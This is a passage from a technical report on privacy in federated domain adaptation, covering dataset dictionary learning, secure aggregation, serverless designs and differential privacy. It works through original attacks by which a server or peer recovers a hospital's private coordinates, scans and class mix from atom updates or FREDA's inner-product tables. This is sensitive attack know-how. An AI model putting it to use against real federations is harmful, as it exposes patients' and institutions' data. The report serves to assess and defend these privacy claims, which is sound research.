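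Clain and colleagues (2026) put the argument most plainly, writing about versions without a server that "the original domain cannot be reconstructed without the barycentric coordinates". One such version is in Clain, Fernandes Montesuma and Ngolè Mboula (2025), *Decentralized Federated Dataset Dictionary Learning for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, where clients pass atoms directly to one another. CEA-List, the French institute behind much of this work, describes the secrecy of the coordinates as "guaranteeing enhanced privacy" on its page *A federated learning approach with distributed multi-source domain adaptation*.

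This claim for FedDaDiL is unusual in federated domain adaptation because it is about the distribution. The privacy claim for KD3A, for example, was supported by a test of whether an attacker could recover images. In the hospital example, someone who has only the two atoms knows that a hospital's scans are at 1 + 4a and 3 + 6a, where a is the hospital's weight on atom 2, but without a, the scans could be anywhere from 1 and 3 to 5 and 9. In the distribution inference game, an adversary with only the atoms would have no advantage in distinguishing two candidate distributions in that range, provided that the atoms were the same for both.

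That condition is strong, because each client uses its own data and coordinates to compute the atoms it returns. The developers' experiments measure accuracy, convergence and message size, but not what a server could infer. Espinoza Castellon and colleagues leave an analysis with differential privacy to future work.

The private part is also very small. With three atoms, a client's coordinates add up to one, so only two of them are independent, while the public part contains thousands of labelled feature vectors. Keeping the coordinates private protects a client more when the barycenters in the hull differ more. If all four hospitals have similar patients and scanners, their data can fit into a narrow hull, and any point in it is then a fair description of T.

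In 2023 experiments on Caltech-Office, Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues tried coordinates from a grid over three atoms, and a wide range of them rebuilt the target about as well as the learned ones. They present this as a strength because the atoms generalise to the target, but it weakens privacy, since a guess at the coordinates may be enough to rebuild the target.

### How this differs from aligning the clients

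FADA and KD3A make the clients' features more alike so that one classifier works for all of them. This requires comparing the clients with each other, using feature vectors in FADA and BatchNorm averages in KD3A. In FedDaDiL, each client compares its data only with the atoms, and the differences between clients remain.

Using a barycenter doesn't distinguish dataset dictionary learning from alignment methods, which can use one too. *Distribution Alignment for One-Shot Federated Learning via Optimal Transport* (Berardini, Pastore and Murino, 2026) introduces SLOT-Align, in which every client sends the server the mean and covariance of its features. The server treats each pair as a Gaussian and computes the barycenter of these Gaussians as a common reference. Each client's features then move towards the reference.

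In the example, the averages of A, T and B are 3.25, 4.5 and 5.75, and their standard deviations are 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. The reference has an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Moving A's data fully to the reference changes its scans from 2 and 4.5 to 3 and 6, and B's scans also become 3 and 6. All three hospitals now have identical features, but the server has each hospital's original average and standard deviation. These are enough to calculate the original scans exactly because each hospital has only two.

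Alignment can also remove differences that a classifier needs, such as those in class mix. In the KD3A example, a feature averages 2.0 at A and 1.2 at T only because pneumonia is more common among A's scans. Shifting both averages to 1.6 moves A's healthy scans to 0.6 and T's to 1.4, although they were identical before. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues cite this kind of trade-off between making features similar and classifying accurately as a reason not to align.

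Another reason to leave the encoder unaligned is that the dictionary's atoms need varied distributions to learn how domains differ. If the encoder gave every hospital the same feature distribution, one atom would be enough to describe them all, and the coordinates would encode nothing.

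## Can the private part be worked out from the dictionary updates?

In FedDaDiL, a client keeps its coordinates private but uses them in every step that changes the atoms. The server has the atoms it sent out at the start of the round and receives the client's version at the end. It can subtract one from the other, as a FedAvg server can with model updates, and look for information about the coordinates in the difference.

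Nobody appears to have published an attack on FedDaDiL. The derivation below is original to this report. It follows from the published update rule and has not been tested experimentally.

### What one step does to the atoms

In the 2024 algorithm of Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues, a client draws n points from every atom and n of its own scans. When two sets have the same number of equally heavy points, some cheapest transport plan pairs them off one to one. Number the points so that partners share a number, and let zₖ(i) be point i of atom k. The client's barycenter then consists of the points

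b(i) = Σₖ αₖ · zₖ(i)

where αₖ is the client's coordinate for atom k. If q(i) is the feature vector of the scan paired with b(i), the loss is

(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖ b(i) − q(i) ‖²

A gradient step moves each atom point against its derivative of this loss. With step size η, the move is

move of zₖ(i) = αₖ · (2η/n) · ( q(i) − b(i) )

The second and third factors do not depend on k, so the points of the different atoms that make up b(i) all move in the same direction, by distances proportional to the client's coordinates. Since the coordinates add up to one, the server can recover αₖ by dividing the distance atom k's point moves by the sum of the distances over all atoms.

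The derivation treats the pairing as fixed while the points move. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues do the same in their 2023 implementation, where they compute gradients without differentiating the transport plans.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two atoms with two points each, and a client with coordinates of 0.75 and 0.25 takes one step of size 0.1.

| | First point | Second point |
| --- | --- | --- |
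| Atom 1, as sent | 0 | 2 |
| Atom 2, as sent | 4 | 8 |
| Client's barycenter | 1 | 3.5 |
| Client's scans | 2 | 6 |
| Gap between scan and barycenter | 1 | 2.5 |
| Atom 1's move | 0.075 | 0.1875 |
| Atom 2's move | 0.025 | 0.0625 |

The server knows the first two rows and the last two. The first points move by a total of 0.1, and atom 1 accounts for 0.075 of that, so its coordinate is 0.075 / 0.1 = 0.75. The second points give the same coordinate, 0.1875 / 0.25 = 0.75.

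With the coordinates, the server can compute the barycenter, 1 and 3.5. Dividing the total moves, 0.1 and 0.25, by 2η/n, which is 0.1 here, gives the gaps, 1 and 2.5. Adding these to the barycenter gives the client's scans, 2 and 6. The server needs the step size to find the gaps, but it normally sets this itself. It can find the coordinates from the ratio alone.

The client also updates its coordinates in the same step, so the server has recovered the old ones. But the server now has everything that goes into the update and can repeat it to get the new ones. With the printed rule, which uses one step size for points and coordinates, the new coordinates are 0 and 1.

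Clain and colleagues argue that nobody can reconstruct a client's domain without its coordinates. That may be true of someone who sees only the finished atoms, but in this example the server obtains both the coordinates and the data from a single upload.

### What a server would get from real features

Real feature vectors make the attack easier. With 2,048 numbers in each vector, a group of partner points gives 2,048 estimates of the same ratio. The server can identify the partners itself because they move in parallel, and two unrelated moves in 2,048 dimensions are almost never parallel.

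Each atom point belongs to one batch per pass, so a single pass moves it once, towards a blend that includes only one scan. Mini-batches therefore hide less than one might expect. The coordinates change slightly between batches, but the server can calculate them for each batch.

For Caltech-Office, the best settings for reconstruction in 2024 were 500 points per atom in batches of 100. One of that benchmark's domains, photographs from a single camera, has only 157 images. If a client with these images drew each batch without repeats, it would use more than 99% of them in one pass, and the server could recover their feature vectors. FADA's clients send vectors of this kind openly. Feature vectors were the only input that helped an attacker rebuild images in tests by Beitollahi and colleagues, so this leak would reveal information about individual records as well as the distribution.

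A source client also moves the atoms' labels. The loss for labelled data includes β times the squared difference between labels, so the label moves are

move of the label yₖ(i) = αₖ · (2ηβ/n) · ( scan's label − barycenter point's label )

When a barycenter point is 70% healthy and 30% pneumonia, its partners' labels move towards pneumonia if the scan shows pneumonia and towards healthy if it doesn't. The server can count these labels to get the class mix of the batch.

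The count reveals the hospital's real mix of classes only if its batches reflect that mix. With class-balanced batches, such as those in the 2023 DaDiL experiments, the count would be the same for every class. Balanced batches would not fully protect a hospital, though, because one with few pneumonia cases has to reuse them, and a server that recovers exact feature vectors can count the distinct ones in each class.

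T has no labels, so the server would recover only feature vectors. It could label them with a classifier trained on the atoms and estimate T's case mix from the predicted labels.

### When the points do not pair off

The batches of points and scans are not always the same size. The best Office-Home setting for reconstruction has 1,950 points per atom and batches of 520, so the last batch matches 390 points to 520 scans. Each point in that batch moves towards a blend of scans, which makes it harder for the server to recover individual feature vectors.

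The coordinates still leak. However the plan divides its mass, each barycenter point takes a total share of αₖ from atom k. If the server adds up the moves of all of an atom's points in a batch, the details of the plan cancel:

total move of atom k = αₖ · 2η · ( average of the client's scans − average of the barycenter )

In the example, the client's scans average 4 and the barycenter averages 2.25, so the two atoms move by a total of 2 × 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.35. Atom 1 accounts for 0.2625 of this and atom 2 for 0.0875, again a ratio of 3 to 1. The server can use the same formula to get the average feature vector of the client's batch without having to find any pairs.

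### Several passes blur the ratio

A client that makes several passes before uploading moves each atom point several times, and the client's coordinates α change during these passes. The server receives only the sum of the moves. Dividing atom k's sum by the sum over all atoms gives an average of αₖ over the steps, weighted by the gap at each step.

Suppose a point takes two steps. The gap is 2 at the first and 1 at the second, and the coordinate of atom 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The server calculates (0.75 × 2 + 0.65 × 1) / 3 = 0.72, which is a reasonable estimate. But if the second gap is −1, because the barycenter overshot the next scan, the server gets (1.5 − 0.65) / 1 = 0.85, which is higher than the coordinate was at either step. Such errors should be common late in training, when the gaps are mostly random differences between batches. A server can reduce them by fitting one ratio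 to all the features of all the points, but it is unclear how well this would work.

Single scans are much better protected, because after ten passes each atom point has moved towards ten different scans and the server can recover at best a blend of them. KD3A's uploads showed the same pattern, with longer local training protecting images but not averages.

FedDaDiL loses little accuracy when clients make more local training passes. On Office 31, a set of product and camera photographs, Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues found that going from one pass to ten lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 88.9% with ensembling and from 89.8% to 89.4% with reconstruction. Clients could therefore train longer locally for privacy, although nobody has measured how much this would hide.

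The first federated version, from 2023, makes the moves harder to trace in a different way. The client appears to take all its local steps on the single batch of atom points it receives, so each point moves many times even in one pass. But this version passes on one client's atoms unmixed, so another client that has the same points from the previous round could also do the subtraction and find that client's coordinates, though it wouldn't know whose they were.

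### The optimiser may break the attack

The derivation depends most on assuming plain gradient steps. Many programs instead use Adam, an optimiser that divides each number's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a constant factor such as αₖ cancels. On Adam's first step, every number moves by about the step size, whatever its gradient. In the example, all four atom points would move by 0.1. The ratio would be 1 to 1, which would reveal to the server only that the client's scans lie above its barycenter.

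The federated papers all give the updates as plain gradient steps, and Espinoza Castellon and colleagues say they use stochastic gradient descent. But the published settings of the original method are hard to reconcile with plain steps. On Caltech-Office, Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues started with atoms of random noise and ran ten iterations with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 200. A plain step closes at most 2 × 0.1 / 200, or 0.1%, of the gap between a barycenter point and its scan. If each iteration goes through the atoms once, ten iterations close about 1% of the gap, and the atoms would still be noise. Yet they produced a classifier that was about 95% accurate.

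The code therefore probably does something the pseudocode leaves out. Adam would explain the numbers, since ten steps of 0.1 can move a feature by a whole unit, but so would a loss that sums over the points instead of averaging. With a summed loss, the attack works as before, with a different constant. The first step in testing the leak is to check the optimiser in the released code.

Even with Adam, the updates reveal some information. If a coordinate is exactly zero throughout a round, the gradient on that atom is zero and the client returns the atom unchanged, unless the optimiser carries over momentum from earlier rounds. On Caltech-Office, 5% of the target's coordinates were zero with three atoms and 24% with eight.

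A server could also try to simulate the client, as Ma and colleagues do for model updates. It would pick candidate coordinates, run the client's procedure with them, and keep the candidate whose atoms most resemble those the client returned. Simulations usually need realistic data, which the atoms can supply. Late in training, the barycenter of the atoms, weighted by the candidate coordinates, approximates the data of a client with those coordinates. This should work with any optimiser the server can copy, though the random choice of batches might hide the differences between candidates.

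All of this needs the client's own version of the atoms. A server that saw only the average over all clients would get a mixture of their coordinates.

This would be easy to test with one simulated client, the released code and a record of the client's true coordinates, because the server's part is only a subtraction and a division. The developers have not reported such a test. The 2024 conference poster by Espinoza Castellon and colleagues lists formalising FedDaDiL's privacy "under differentially private optimal transport" as future work. Other researchers proposed this combination of noise and transport plans for domain adaptation in 2019.

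### The secret is one or two numbers

The server may not need the dictionary updates to work out a client's private coordinates, because there are so few to guess. With K atoms, only K − 1 coordinates are free. The best settings for Office-Home used three atoms for reconstruction and two for ensembling, which leaves two free coordinates in the first case and one in the second. By comparison, the three public atoms contain 3 × 1,950 × (2,048 + 65), or about 12.4 million numbers, where 65 is the number of classes.

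If an attacker rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.05, two atoms allow 21 combinations, three allow 231, and six, the most that any of the five benchmarks needed, allow about 53,000. A computer can build the barycenter for each combination. The attacker then needs some fact about the client to recognise the right one, and a small fact may be enough.

In the earlier example, T's scans are at 3 and 6, atom 1 is at 1 and 3, and atom 2 is at 5 and 9. The atoms average 2 and 7, and the average of a barycenter is the weighted average of the atoms' averages. If T's weight on atom 2 is a, T's scans average 2 + 5a. Someone who learns that T's scans average 4.5 can solve for a = ½ and rebuild T's whole dataset, including the labels.

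An approximate average is enough. Suppose 25 of T's patients transfer to hospital A and bring their scans. T's scans have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the average of 25 representative scans is off by about 0.3, and the estimate of a is off by 0.06. Hospital A could then locate T's two scans to within about 0.24 and 0.36 of their true positions. Transferred patients may be sicker than the rest, which would bias the estimate, but with real features hospital A would have 2,048 averages to fit and only one or two unknowns.

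The atoms therefore make small leaks more serious. Someone who has them can use T's average feature vector to identify one distribution from a small family, which gives the spread, the labels and the relations between features as well as the average. Keeping the coordinates private protects T only if T's averages also stay private, and other methods, such as KD3A, reveal averages.

Making the secret longer would be a weak defence. It would require more atoms, and the extra coordinates are zero more and more often as atoms are added. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues also found that dictionaries of three atoms or fewer worked best on Office-Home.

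### The encoder reveals the sources first

For A, B and C, much of this may not matter, because the server may already have a good estimate of each source's class mix when the dictionary stage begins. By then it holds the 12 models that each source uploaded while training the encoder, and it knows the settings that attacks on model updates need, such as the batch size of 32 and the learning rate of 0.01.

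The BatchNorm averages in the uploads can also help the server find the sources' coordinates. They are not averages of the final feature vectors that the dictionary uses, and the encoder keeps changing after each upload, so the server can't solve for the coordinates directly, as it could in T's example. But it has the encoder and could train a model on public images to estimate the feature averages from the BatchNorm averages. A rough estimate might be enough, since there are only two numbers to find.

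T normally takes no part in this stage, but Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues allow an exception when the clients train the encoder with an adaptation method such as KD3A. T's BatchNorm averages would then enter the model that every source receives, and T would lose the protection of staying out.

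## Does hiding individual contributions, or removing the server, protect a client?

Every attack described so far starts from one client's message, such as its model, its class sums or its version of the atoms. Secure aggregation hides that message from the server, which sees only the total over all clients. In serverless designs, clients exchange their messages directly.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

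Suppose the server needs the total number of pneumonia scans at hospitals A, B and C, which have 3,000, 1,200 and 100. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number that the server doesn't know. One of the two adds it to its count and the other subtracts it. Each hospital then adds 10,000 if its result is negative, and keeps only the last four digits.

| Hospital | Count | Masks | Upload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
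| A | 3,000 | + 5,218 (with B) + 731 (with C) | 8,949 |
| B | 1,200 | − 5,218 (with A) + 8,046 (with C) | 4,028 |
| C | 100 | − 731 (with A) − 8,046 (with B) | 1,323 |

The uploads add up to 14,300, and the last four digits give the right total, 4,300. The server learns nothing else, because each upload is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9,999, whatever the client's count is.

The same masking works for every weight of a model, once the clients have rounded the weights to whole numbers. For FedAvg, A can multiply its weights by its scan count, 6,000, and upload the products and the count, all masked. The server then divides the total of the products by the total count. Practical protocols also need a way to remove the leftover masks when a client drops out mid-round.

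### Which messages are sums

Secure aggregation works with any method in which the server needs only a total across clients. FedAvg is one such method, so secure aggregation can protect the stage in which FedDaDiL's source clients use it to train the encoder. FedCGS and GH-OFL also need only totals of the clients' class sums and second moments, and the server in the 2024 version of FedDaDiL takes a plain average of the clients' atoms. FedCOF's covariance formula uses each client's class averages, but the server would need only a sum if each client computed its own term. Each client would then have to send a matrix as large as the covariance, which FedCOF was designed to avoid.

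Secure aggregation doesn't suit the 2023 version of FedDaDiL, because the server keeps one client's atoms and discards the rest. Masks could hide which client the atoms came from, but not the atoms themselves. It doesn't suit KD3A either, because the target T needs each source's model separately for the knowledge vote. KD3A then merges the models with a weighted sum, which could be computed securely, but by then T has all of them. FedPFT and MPFT train a classifier on a collection of mixtures or prototypes, and adding these together would destroy the information the server needs.

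### A total over three clients hides little

Federated learning on phones adds up thousands of contributions, but the standard adaptation benchmarks have three to six domains, with one client for each. If hospital C tells the server its count of 100, the server can subtract it from the total of 4,300 and learn that A and B have 4,200 cases between them. If B also shares its count, the server can work out A's.

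When only two clients train a model together, each can recover the other's model without colluding with anyone. Office 31 has three domains, so when one of them is the target, only two source clients train the encoder. After each round, both receive the average of their two models. Either can double the average and subtract its own model to get the other's. The masks then hide each client's model from the server, which may be a neutral party, but not from the other client, which may be a competitor.

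When T joins for the dictionary stage, there are three versions of the atoms, and each client can work out the sum of the other two. Trying to recover coordinates from that sum gives an average of the two clients' coordinates, weighted by the gap between each client's data and its barycenter. If one client has a coordinate of 0.75 and a gap of 2, and the other has a coordinate of 0.25 and a gap of 1, the result is (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1) / 3 = 0.58, which is neither client's coordinate.

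A total can still reveal a lot about the largest client. Suppose the server knows how many scans each hospital has and can guess the pneumonia rates at B and C to within five percentage points, perhaps from published reports. Its estimate of their combined cases is off by at most 150 + 50 = 200, so its estimate of A's rate is off by at most 200 / 6,000, or 3.3 percentage points.

Totals also reveal individual contributions when membership changes. If a new hospital joins and the clients repeat FedCGS on otherwise unchanged data, subtracting the old totals from the new ones gives exactly the new hospital's class counts, sums and second moments.

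### Comparing totals from different rounds

In large federations the server picks a different group of clients in each round, so it can compare totals from different groups. Suppose each client contributes one fixed number. If A and B add up to 5, A and C to 4, and B and C to 3, the server can work out that A contributed 3, B contributed 2 and C contributed 1.

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, turned this into an attack for a server that follows the protocol. It needs the totals, a list of who took part in each round and some data of its own. To find out which clients trained on a particular record, the server does the following:

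1. In every round it computes updates from its own data, some with the record and some without, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier gives each update a score, which is a weighted sum of the update's entries.
2. It applies the same weights to the total it received. Because the score is a weighted sum, the result is the sum of the participating clients' scores.
3. It uses regression over many rounds to estimate each client's average score. The scores change from round to round, so the equations hold only approximately.
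4. It looks for the assignment of "has the record" and "does not have it" that best explains the totals, given how the scores were distributed in step 1.

Kerkouche and colleagues ran experiments with 50 clients, 5 of which had the property the server was looking for. They tested for a particular record and for two kinds of sabotage, in which clients send updates that damage the model. Ten clients took part in each of 300 rounds, and the server's own data was a tenth of the training images. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the server finds most of the 5 clients and flags few others. Flagging all 50 would score 18%. They report that the attack's lowest score in any scenario was 69%, compared with 56% for an older approach that first reconstructs each client's whole update. The attack needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients, and its accuracy fell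 when the federation grew to 100 or 200 clients.

They did not test attacks on class proportions, which look like an easier target. The bias gradient that reveals a class's share is already a single entry of the update. The attack on records weakened as datasets grew because each record has less influence in a larger dataset, but the influence of the class mix doesn't shrink in this way.

Four hospitals that all take part in every round are safe from this attack because the server gets the same combination each time. If the server only ever gets A + B + C, it can't separate the three, however many rounds there are. A federation this small should therefore skip a round when a hospital is offline.

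### FREDA: masks around an adaptation method

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Regression*, Baykara, Ünal and colleagues (2024) built masking into their adaptation method, FREDA, from the start. They used it to predict a person's age from chemical marks at 12,980 sites on their DNA. They split 1,866 labelled source samples at random among two, four or eight clients. The target had 1,001 samples, including some from tissues that the sources lacked.

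For each site, FREDA uses the source data to build a model that predicts that site's mark from the marks at all other sites. The target checks how well its own samples fit these predictions and gives each site a weight, which is higher where the fit is worse. The source clients then train a linear model for age that relies less on sites with high weights. With two or four source clients, its average error was 5.41 years, compared with 5.31 for the same approach on pooled data.

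The clients mask their updates to the linear model, as in the pneumonia example. This is a sensible protection with four or eight source clients, but with two, each can subtract its own contribution from the result to find the other's, as described above.

The target sends its weights to everyone without a mask. Baykara and colleagues argue that nobody can infer anything meaningful about the target from them, because they are averages over many samples. Averaging helps protect single samples, but the averages still describe the target's distribution. In the published setting, a site's weight is (1 − c)³, where c is the average probability, under the source model, of a value at least as far from the prediction as the target's. If the target follows the source pattern exactly, c is 0.5 and the weight is 0.125. If every target sample is two standard deviations from the prediction, c is 0.05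 and the weight is 0.87. A source client can therefore tell which of the 12,980 sites behave differently at the target, and roughly by how much, though not in which direction. The target also sends separate weights for each tissue, which reveals which tissues it has.

The server may learn much more. To build the site models, it needs the inner product of every pair of samples in the federation, which is the sum over sites of the products of their values. The clients mask their data so that the server gets the correct inner products without seeing the values. From the inner products, the server can calculate the distance between any two samples. It can therefore also calculate how spread out each client's data is and how far the target's average is from each source's, though it can't tell which site is which.

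However, the model for site 1 has to leave site 1 out, so the server needs a separate table for every site. Suppose there are two sites, and two people have the values (1, 2) and (3, 1) across them. Their inner product is 2 without site 1 and 3 without site 2. The sum, 5, is their inner product over both sites, so the product of their values at site 1 is 5 − 2 = 3. The same subtraction on each person's inner product with themselves gives 1 and 9, the squares of their values at site 1. These results show that the two values are either 1 and 3 or −1 and −3. With P sites, the tables add up to P − 1 times the full table, so the server can divide the sum by P − 1 and then subtract as before.

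If FREDA runs as its formulas describe, the server can thus reconstruct every client's samples, except for one unknown sign per site. Baykara and colleagues don't consider a server that compares tables in their security analysis. Their released code may compute the tables differently, which would need checking before anyone relied on FREDA with an untrusted server.

### Exchanging atoms without a server

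De-FedDaDiL, the serverless version of FedDaDiL that Clain and colleagues published in 2025, starts with every client creating its own random atoms and coordinates. In each round, a client:

1. sends its atoms to a randomly chosen peer;
2. receives another client's atoms and averages them with its own;
3. trains the averaged atoms and its coordinates on its own data, and keeps the coordinates to itself.

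The clients never end up with a single shared dictionary, but their versions become more alike. On Office-Home, the largest distance between barycenters computed from different clients' atoms fell steadily during training.

In DeFed-GMM-DaDiL, the 2026 method by Clain and colleagues, the atoms are Gaussian mixtures. Each mixture component has a mean, variances and a list of class probabilities. In the replacement variant, each client replaces its atoms in every round with those of one random peer. In the aggregation variant, it averages its atoms with those of two random peers. In both variants, the client then takes a gradient step on its own data.

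The 2025 paper lists privacy among the gains from removing the server, and the 2026 paper says that central aggregation exposes clients to inference from their updates, but neither tests what a peer could infer. Without a server, no single party receives every client's atoms in every round. However, in the 2024 version of FedDaDiL, the other hospitals see only the atoms averaged over all clients, whereas in De-FedDaDiL, T sends its own version of the atoms to a possible rival in every round.

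### What a peer can compare

To recover T's coordinates from its atoms, an attacker needs the atoms from just before and just after T's training. FedDaDiL's server has both. A peer receives the atoms after training but may not know which atoms T started from.

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) faced the same problem with model weights in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*. They found three situations in which an attacking peer knows the starting point: all clients begin with the same model, their models have become identical, or the attacker receives the messages of all the victim's neighbours. In the third, the attacker doesn't need to know who the neighbours are, because it can average different groups of the models it received and pick the group whose average is closest to the victim's next model.

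In De-FedDaDiL, clients don't start from the same atoms because each client creates its own. Their atoms are also unlikely to become identical, because each client pulls its copy towards its own data in every round. Late in training, hospital A could approximate T's starting point with its own atoms, but the two may still differ by as much as the change A wants to measure.

Suppose clients choose peers at random and, in De-FedDaDiL, each client receives exactly one set of atoms per round. The table shows how often the messages would give one particular observer both the start and the result of T's training.

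| Design and observer | Three clients | Four clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedDaDiL, the server | every round | every round |
| De-FedDaDiL, a peer | never | 1 round in 27 |
| DeFed-GMM-DaDiL with replacement, a peer | 3 in 8 | 5 in 27 |
| DeFed-GMM-DaDiL with aggregation, a peer | every round | 4 in 27 |

In De-FedDaDiL, A knows T's starting point only if A and T swapped atoms in the same round, because then A has both halves of the average. With four clients, this happens in one round out of nine, and T must then pick A again in the next round, a one-in-three chance. With three clients, a swap never happens because it would leave the third client with no partner.

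When clients replace their atoms with a peer's, A knows T's starting point if T copied A's atoms or if both copied the same peer. With aggregation and three clients, the size of the Office 31 federation, each client receives all the others' atoms, so every peer is in the same position as FedDaDiL's server. The result of the final step never leaves the client.

Observers can also pool what they see. If A and B do this against T in a four-client De-FedDaDiL, the chance of success rises from 1 in 27 to 8 in 27. A single success may be enough, because T's coordinates change slowly late in training and its data does not change.

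In DeFed-GMM-DaDiL, a successful comparison could at best recover the averages and variances of the mixture that describes the client's data, because the client trains on that mixture and not on the scans. If each component summarizes many scans, individual patients stay hidden, but the attacker still gets a compact description of the hospital's distribution.

Any peer that receives a source's atoms in the first exchange can see which diseases the source treats, even without knowing the atoms' starting values. All clients begin with equal probabilities for every class. A source's training moves these probabilities towards the classes it has, while T's training leaves them unchanged because T has no labels. The peer may not see how common each disease is, because each class gets the same number of components.

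### The dispute over peer-to-peer learning

Researchers had already debated whether removing the server protects clients in ordinary federated learning. Pasquini and colleagues simulated networks of clients that trained image classifiers and averaged their models only with their neighbours. Attacks that test whether an image was in a client's training set worked better on the model that client shared with its neighbours than on the combined model a server would send out. The gap was large while the clients' models differed and closed once they matched.

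They explain this with a trade-off. In a sparse network, a client's model depends mostly on its own data and that of a few neighbours, so the model reveals more about that data. Adding connections reduces this leakage, but also lets each client compare more models. When an attacker received the messages of all the victim's neighbours, it could isolate the victim's gradient and rebuild recognisable images from a batch of 16. They conclude that no network without a server protects a client from its peers as well as a server does.

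El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) that an attacker can also recover data from clients that don't send it messages directly. In a chain of 31 clients, an attacker at one end recovered informative images from clients up to 28 steps away. But each client had only one image, the learning rate was tiny, and the attacker knew exactly how the clients averaged their models. De-FedDaDiL's peers change at random, so an attacker would have to find out which clients averaged with each other in every round.

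The replies dispute how general these results are. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) objects that Pasquini and colleagues used a form of averaging that mixes the models badly, gave some attackers as much power as a server and ignored protocols in which peers change at random. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) argues that protocols built on distributed optimisation, which do more than average models with neighbours, do have a privacy advantage. It accepts the criticism that many papers claim better privacy for serverless learning without giving an argument.

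For dataset dictionaries, the objection about random peers is partly right, since changing partners lowers a De-FedDaDiL peer's chance to 1 in 27. Changing partners matters less with four hospitals than with hundreds, because all four meet each other within a few rounds. The claim in the De-FedDaDiL papers is reasonable if a hospital mainly distrusts the server, but not if it mainly distrusts the other hospitals.

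Combining the two defences only works if the network is complete. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied clients that use secure aggregation among their neighbours, so that each learns only a sum. Suppose clients A and B collude. If A receives the sum of T's and C's contributions, and B's sum includes C's but not T's, they can work out C's contribution from B's sum and then T's from A's. Yu and colleagues also give a method for harder cases, where every colluding client has several honest neighbours and the weights in the sums are secret. It recovers the clients' updates in the first round, when all clients start from the same model. In later rounds it recovers their models but not their updates, because the attackers don't know each client's starting model. A peer in De-FedDaDiL faces the same obstacle.

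If every client is connected to every other and all sums use equal weights, colluding clients all hold the same sum and gain nothing by comparing. Pasquini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but think this arrangement requires too much communication, since each client then communicates as much as a server. That objection applies to large networks, but four hospitals could easily average their atoms this way, with each sending masked atoms to the other three. Any two colluding hospitals could then learn only the sum of the other two's atoms, and it would take three to isolate the fourth's.

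## Does differential privacy hide a client's distribution?

Secure aggregation stops protecting a client once enough of the other clients collude. Differential privacy still works in that case, because each client can add random noise to its own message before sending it. But the usual guarantee protects single records, and a distribution describes all of a client's records together.

### The guarantee and the noise

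Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a message. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible messages,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0, no message is more than 2.7 times as likely with Mrs Jones's scan in the data as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her scan was included can be at most 73% sure of it after reading the message. Anything the server later computes from the message has the same guarantee.

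Delta allows for rare messages that break the limit. It has to be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a client that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/n.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result. For a single number, a client can draw noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the sensitivity divided by epsilon. For a list of numbers, the usual choice is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds independent bell-curve noise to every number. Beitollahi and colleagues use it with a standard deviation of

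σ = (sensitivity / ε) · √(2 ln(2/δ))

Here the sensitivity is the greatest straight-line distance one record can move the whole list. Feature vectors can be very long, so the client first clips them, shortening any vector longer than a chosen limit R to length R.

### A class count stays almost exact

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans and 3,000 of them show pneumonia. One scan changes the count by at most 1, so an epsilon of 1 requires Laplace noise with a scale of 1, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 scans. The server receives something like 3,001 or 2,998 and divides by 10,000. Its estimate of the pneumonia share is typically off by about 0.014 percentage points.

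This noise is tiny compared with sampling variation. If 30% of the patients in a region have pneumonia, the number of cases in a random sample of 10,000 typically varies by about 46. Noise of 1.4 scans therefore adds practically nothing to the uncertainty about the region, and the server can still see the hospital's own share almost exactly. It would win the distribution inference game every time, as it does with exact counts.

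### A class average depends on the size of the class

Suppose the encoder produces 512 features and the client clips each feature vector to a length of 1, then averages the n vectors in a class. The sensitivity of this average is 2/n, because replacing one vector with its opposite moves the average by that much. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 9.9/n for each feature. The 512 errors are independent, so the length of the noise vector is about √512, or 22.6, times that standard deviation.

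| Images in the class | Noise per feature | Length of the noise vector | Longest possible average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.99 | 22 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00099 | 0.02 | 1 |

With 100 images, the noise vector is more than twice as long as the average it hides, so the server can't locate the class in feature space. With 10,000 images, the server receives the average almost unchanged.

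Even the 100-image class is less safe than it looks in the table. An attacker in the distribution inference game only has to tell two candidates apart, so it can ignore every direction except the one in which they differ. Suppose the hospital uses one of two makes of scanner, and their class averages are 0.2 apart. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.099, so an attacker who picks the nearer candidate is right 84% of the time. With ten images, the attacker would be right only 54% of the time, but the message would also be nearly useless for training.

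### Whose data the guarantee covers

The definition leaves open what counts as one record, and in a federation there are three common answers.

| Guarantee | What must look alike | Who adds the noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record-level, at the client | One client's data before and after a change to one record | Each client |
| Client-level, at the server | The federation's result with and without one client | A server that the clients trust |
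| Client-level, at the client | The messages of any two clients, whatever their data | Each client |

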